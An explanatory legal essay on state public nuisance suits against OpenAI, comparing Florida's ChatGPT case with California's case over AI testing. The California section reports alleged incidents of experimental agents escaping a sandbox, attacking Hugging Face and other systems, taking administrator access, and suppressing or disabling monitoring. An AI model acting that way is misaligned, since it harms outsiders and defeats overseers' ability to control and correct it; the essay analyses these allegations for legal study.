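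Florida asks the court to find that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" is a public nuisance. Read literally, that covers all of OpenAI's business of offering ChatGPT in the state. New Mexico's judge was more careful to let Meta's business keep running. The injunctions Florida requests are narrower than the finding and would stop the alleged unfair practices, require warnings about ChatGPT's risks, and require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. Florida also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer statute, twice New Mexico's maximum.

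Count IV gave OpenAI a way to move the case from state to federal court. Defendants can often do this because they come from another state, but that rule does not apply when the plaintiff is a state, so OpenAI needed a question of federal law. Florida's consumer statute treats a breach of certain other laws as an unfair practice, and in Count IV the state uses it to enforce the standards in COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. The state alleges that ChatGPT collects data before a child or parent has seen any terms of service, and that tens of thousands of its users in Florida are under 13.

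Florida tried to keep its case in state court by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint and describing the references to federal statutes as evidence of public policy. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, citing the federal children's privacy law, and in September a federal judge sent it back. That ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so a Florida judge still has to decide whether the state's nuisance law applies to a chatbot.

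### California v. OpenAI

California's suit focuses on how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and much less on ChatGPT's conversations with users, which are central to Florida's case.

The suit grew out of a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

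OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". California argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, deliberately tested them without safeguards that it builds into its public models, and used a sandbox with exploitable flaws. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

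The state also describes later discoveries. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked or gained unauthorized access to:

- databases of code that many applications depend on;
- informational websites that the public relies on;
- foreign government databases containing health information;
- OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. That number is hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control or say how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the company. But even a few more attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July would make it difficult to treat that attack as a freak accident.

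Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own research and disclosures. According to Boone, the company said in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures make the state's account more credible, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failures. They also show one risk of suits like this, which is that a company supplies evidence against itself when it publishes its problems.

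California had opened a formal investigation by late September and served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

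#### The legal claims

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it was breaking its own internal policies. Like an ordinary consumer protection suit, this claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements matched its conduct, so the state could win it without proving that AI testing endangers the public at large.

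The nuisance claim does depend on that danger. California argues that governments, businesses and anyone with an internet-connected device should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. The factory comparison from the Meta trial fits rather well, with the testing environment as the factory and the agents that escape from it as the smoke. Hugging Face did not have to sign up for ChatGPT to be harmed, just as people downwind of a factory do not have to buy its products to be harmed by its smoke. OpenAI also still controls the testing, whereas the lead paint companies had long since sold their product.

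The comparison is weaker on the scale of the harm, because a factory's smoke affects everyone in the town, whereas the attacks that California describes hit particular websites, databases and companies. To show a danger to the wider public, the state points to the risk that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). California must therefore persuade a judge that separate attacks, together with the risk of worse ones, already amount to a public nuisance.

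California is seeking an order to abate the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, which can include making a company give up profits. Boone reported that Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender whatever it earned from the allegedly risky practices. Barmann reported that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them. Abatement would presumably mean better containment and monitoring of experimental models. That could affect OpenAI's research everywhere, because the company cannot easily run separate experiments for California. New Mexico's order against Meta, by contrast, applied only to users in that state.

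#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and wants practical safety standards for the whole industry.

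The point about other labs is more relevant to whether the testing was unreasonable, and it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. If every lab struggled to contain its agents despite careful precautions, OpenAI could argue that no reasonable developer would have done better. But if others prevented similar attacks with stronger safeguards, the comparison would help California. OpenAI also could not easily excuse the state's more specific allegations, such as the missed warnings before July, by pointing to competitors.

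Pusateri's complaint about being singled out also raises a practical problem, because a court order would bind OpenAI but leave its competitors free to test their models as they liked. No state is known to have sued any of those competitors over how they test their models. Four nonprofit groups took a broader approach in November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI together to stop them from developing certain advanced systems, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

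## What stands in the way of a nuisance claim against an AI developer?

No court is known to have decided whether developing or running an AI model can be a public nuisance, and scholars have written little about it. RAND's 2024 primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, has about two pages on public nuisance and twelve on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable. His view could carry some weight with judges because he is helping to draft the American Law Institute's project on the subject, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

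Judges will therefore have to reason mostly from older nuisance cases. Florida's suit mainly concerns a chatbot that allegedly harmed its users or helped them harm others, while California's concerns AI agents that attacked strangers' computers during testing. Most of the obstacles are harder for Florida to overcome.

### Public or private harm

ChatGPT allegedly harmed people in separate conversations, so they resemble landowners along a polluted stream, who each have a private claim. The Illinois court's reasoning in *Beretta*, the gun case, would also rule out the argument that mass shootings are a more public harm because anyone could be a victim.

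Kendrick points out that a wrongful death suit over opioids addresses one family's loss but not the harm to the wider community. Florida could similarly concede that each user's injury is private and still try to prove a wider harm, as New Mexico did. Florida's request for damages is harder to justify. Merrill argues that governments' costs from a widespread social problem are no different in kind from those of hospitals, insurers and employers, so governments do not meet the special injury rule. A federal court dismissed a nuisance suit by hospitals against tobacco companies on similar grounds.

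The victims in California's case could also each sue for their own losses, and Hugging Face is a private company rather than a public resource such as a road. But private ownership has not always defeated a nuisance claim. In 1895 the US Supreme Court approved the use of public nuisance to stop a strike on privately owned railways.

The code databases that OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked may be the best modern comparison to a railway, because tampering with them could affect anyone who uses software built from that code. Hugging Face itself is less essential than a railway. California would have a stronger case if it could show that the attacks disrupted services for people who had no dealings with the companies attacked.

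### Product liability

Oklahoma's Supreme Court excluded lawful products from nuisance law, and Ohio's Supreme Court held that a product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of such products. New Jersey's Supreme Court warned in a 2007 lead paint case that nuisance claims could make manufacturers of ordinary consumer products strictly liable.

Florida has exposed itself to this objection by also suing OpenAI for strict product liability. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can argue that product liability law already covers the harm and that the state is using nuisance to avoid proving a defect. Florida's product liability counts may fail, however, if ChatGPT is a service. The state can plead both theories for now and argue that they serve different purposes, because product liability compensates injured users while abatement ends a continuing harm to the community. The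 Ohio counties' claims failed despite that distinction, but Florida's courts do not have to follow Ohio's or Oklahoma's.

California largely avoids the problem because OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within its own company, among the limits on the scope of product liability. OpenAI could reply that testing is part of making a lawful product, and Oklahoma's ruling did cover manufacturing. But a factory that makes lawful goods can still create a nuisance with its smoke, and the lead paint claim succeeded in California's courts even though the companies had sold a product.

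Negligence may be a more serious rival to California's nuisance claim. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for cases in which a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. The victim could take such a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. That would make it much easier for a company like Hugging Face to bring its own suit against OpenAI, and a judge might ask what a nuisance claim adds. California could answer that a victim may accept compensation, which would not make OpenAI's next experiment safer for everyone else.

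### Control and causation

OpenAI can change or withdraw ChatGPT at any time, so it cannot easily use the argument about control that helped Johnson & Johnson in Oklahoma. It has a better argument on causation. When a user commits suicide or shoots other people, OpenAI can say that the user's own decision caused the deaths.

Drug makers used a similar defence against people who sued over their own addictions, and some states bar plaintiffs from recovering for injuries that result from their own crimes. A state that sues on behalf of the public avoids those rules but must still prove that the company contributed materially to the harm. Florida can argue that OpenAI should have expected vulnerable and dangerous people to use ChatGPT, much as the New Mexico judge found that Meta should have expected people to misuse its chatbots.

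But individual tragedies do not show how many deaths or crimes would have happened without ChatGPT. Florida would need something like New Mexico's statewide survey, and even that was open to challenge. Kendrick argues that if other people or institutions also contributed to the harm, a court can divide the cost of abatement among those responsible. In a New York opioid trial, the jury assigned 10% of the responsibility to the state, which was supposed to monitor excessive prescriptions.

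No user or criminal came between OpenAI and the attacks that California describes. OpenAI could argue that its agents disobeyed instructions, but a program is not a person and cannot take the blame in OpenAI's place. Accepting loss of control as a defence would also reward developers for weak containment.

Kendrick gives the example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, has to leave a trailer sticking out into the road. The driver must take reasonable care to protect others on the road even if he cannot move the trailer. By the same reasoning, a company may act reasonably when it starts an activity and still become liable if it does too little once the danger is clear. That makes the alleged warning signs before the July attack important, and OpenAI's safeguards since then could count in its favor. Kendrick says it is unclear how a court would treat a defendant that responded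 reasonably, because there are hardly any examples in modern nuisance cases.

Merrill objects that companies in modern nuisance suits had no settled duty comparable to a driver's duty to warn others about an obstruction, which every driver knows. This objection is stronger against Florida's suit than against California's, because developers can reasonably disagree about how a chatbot should respond to a distressed user, but hardly anyone thinks breaking into a stranger's computer is acceptable.

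### Harm that has not happened

A state can use public nuisance to act before anyone suffers harm. Even Merrill, a leading critic of modern nuisance suits, argued in *Public Nuisance as Risk Regulation* (2022) that this was one of the claim's central functions, because the common law otherwise mostly compensates people for actual losses.

Courts still need some idea of how likely the harm must be. In New Mexico it must be "highly probable", a standard from the 1994 case *Los Ranchos*. Courts in Florida and California would apply their own states' rules but face the same question.

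Florida mostly alleges harm that has already happened and is continuing, so its case depends less on predictions. California can use past attacks to argue that more are likely. If, for illustration, each test had a 1% chance of letting an agent escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63% after 100 independent tests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% after 300. Even a small risk per test can therefore make an escape very likely if a company keeps testing. OpenAI's 80 or more reported losses of control would support this argument if enough of them threatened outsiders.

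This argument is much harder to make about a catastrophe. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability, and experts disagree widely about it. Someone who put the chance at 10% would have good reason to want stronger precautions, but 10% is not "highly probable". A standard based on probability alone also leaves out how bad the outcome would be.

A state could try to get around this by arguing that testing dangerous models without adequate containment is itself a nuisance. It would then have to prove that the testing was unsafe, but not that a disaster was likely. Merrill notes that legislatures used nuisance law to stop people from storing gunpowder in cities, although most stores presumably never exploded. But legislatures had singled out gunpowder, whereas a judge would have to decide without that guidance which AI experiments were too dangerous.

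Waiting for the harm and then suing for damages is a poor answer to the largest risks. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil points out that damages for an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no functioning court. But the largest risks are also the ones for which a state would struggle most to meet a "highly probable" standard. California, for example, has a stronger case about repeated break-ins than about a future attack on the power grid.

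### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects companies from liability only for content supplied by others, and ChatGPT generates its own answers. OpenAI might argue that the answers derive from other people's writing and users' prompts. That argument would be stronger if ChatGPT had reproduced a passage from a website than if it had given new advice to a suicidal teenager.

If a state avoids Section 230 by arguing that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own content, those answers may also be OpenAI's speech, which the First Amendment protects.

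A federal judge in Florida considered the speech question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first tort cases about a chatbot built on a large general-purpose model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI's bots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the bots' output and users' right to receive it. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words a language model strings together should qualify. She let product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its bots expressed.

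The ruling is of limited help to Florida. Judge Conway refused to dismiss the case early, but she did not decide that a chatbot's output can never be speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Her decision also does not bind Florida's state courts.

Free speech protections could also limit what a court orders. New Mexico's judge was willing to restrict Meta's chatbots but not its recommendation algorithms. A narrow order to protect children would probably be easier to defend than one that gave a judge general control over ChatGPT's answers. Florida's claims about OpenAI's marketing are even safer, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

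These defences are much weaker against California. An agent that breaks into a server is not hosting someone else's post, and writing code to do it does not make the break-in protected speech.

### Federal preemption

Congress could end many of these suits by preempting, or overriding, state law. It did so for the gun industry with a 2005 law that, as Merrill notes, largely ended nuisance suits against gun manufacturers. The law also required courts to dismiss pending cases.

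As of early December 2026, Congress has apparently passed no comparable law for AI, despite several attempts:

- **July 2025:** The Senate defeated an effort to restrict state regulation of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute.
- **December 2025:** A leading House Republican signalled that a defense bill would not include preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump then issued an executive order on a national AI policy, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The order called for legislation that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on child safety, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.
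- **March 2026:** The White House urged Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The proposal did not itself change the law, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) explains.
- **June 2026:** A Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
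- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

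The effect of a federal preemption law on nuisance suits would depend on its wording. California's nuisance statute does not mention AI, so a law that preempted only "state AI laws" might not affect it. A law that preempted state rules on developers' liability would be more likely to block the claim. An exception for child safety might save part of Florida's case but would do little for California's.

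Until Congress acts, OpenAI could argue that existing federal regulation preempts a state nuisance claim. Oil companies succeeded with a version of this argument in 2021, when a federal appeals court held that the Clean Air Act preempted New York City's nuisance claims over climate change. But no federal scheme regulates AI developers in as much detail, and Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of models before their release "anemic". Even in the opioid cases, where federal agencies closely regulated the drugs, most courts ignored or rejected preemption arguments, according to research that Kendrick cites.

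### Whether courts should allow these suits

Merrill would reject most modern nuisance suits even if they overcame these obstacles. He objects to the vague definition and also argues that elected legislatures should settle contested policy questions. He thinks states passed nuisance statutes to preserve their power over familiar problems such as blocked roads, not to give judges authority over every social problem.

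Merrill also thinks the suits deter harm poorly, because the wealthiest companies may not be the most culpable. Pill-mill doctors helped cause the opioid crisis but had too little money to be attractive targets, and government agencies that failed to stop it were largely immune. The companies that do get sued may pass the cost on to customers or stop selling something useful, and he worries that patients in severe pain could lose access to opioids as a result.

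Kendrick accepts that nuisance suits are rarely the best solution but defends them when regulation fails. The Food and Drug Administration approved 27 new opioids between 2009 and 2015, during the epidemic. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later admitted that it had conspired for at least ten years to defraud the federal agency that polices controlled drugs. Private suits against opioid makers mostly failed. Kendrick wants judges to examine what regulators did in each case, and to defer more to an agency that had all the facts and made a considered decision about the risk.

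Merrill replies that almost everyone already wanted action on opioids, and that better controls on their distribution would have done more good than large payments to governments. He also warns that suits meant to prompt legislation can backfire, as the gun suits did in 2005.

Florida's suit fits Merrill's criticism fairly well. Like opioids, ChatGPT is useful to many people and allegedly dangerous to some, and other people and institutions share the blame for many of the harms. If a judge declared the sale of ChatGPT a nuisance, other developers would learn little about what they had to change. Florida also has a consumer protection statute that addresses much of the same conduct more precisely.

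Kendrick's argument is more persuasive than Merrill's in California's case. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop dangerous conduct, which is closer to the traditional nuisance suits that Merrill accepts than to the tobacco cases. Regulation is weak, and OpenAI knows far more about its experiments than any agency does. Merrill's concern about democracy still has some force, because a judge would have to decide how much containment is enough. That is a technical question, and the answer would affect AI research well beyond California.

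Liability also affects what developers find out and disclose. A lawsuit can force a company to reveal what it already knows, which supports Kendrick's view. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to do so. California's use of OpenAI's disclosures could make OpenAI's competitors more afraid that their own disclosures will be used against them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. Merrill and Kendrick would both prefer effective regulation to lawsuits, but they disagree about whether courts should step in when it is missing.
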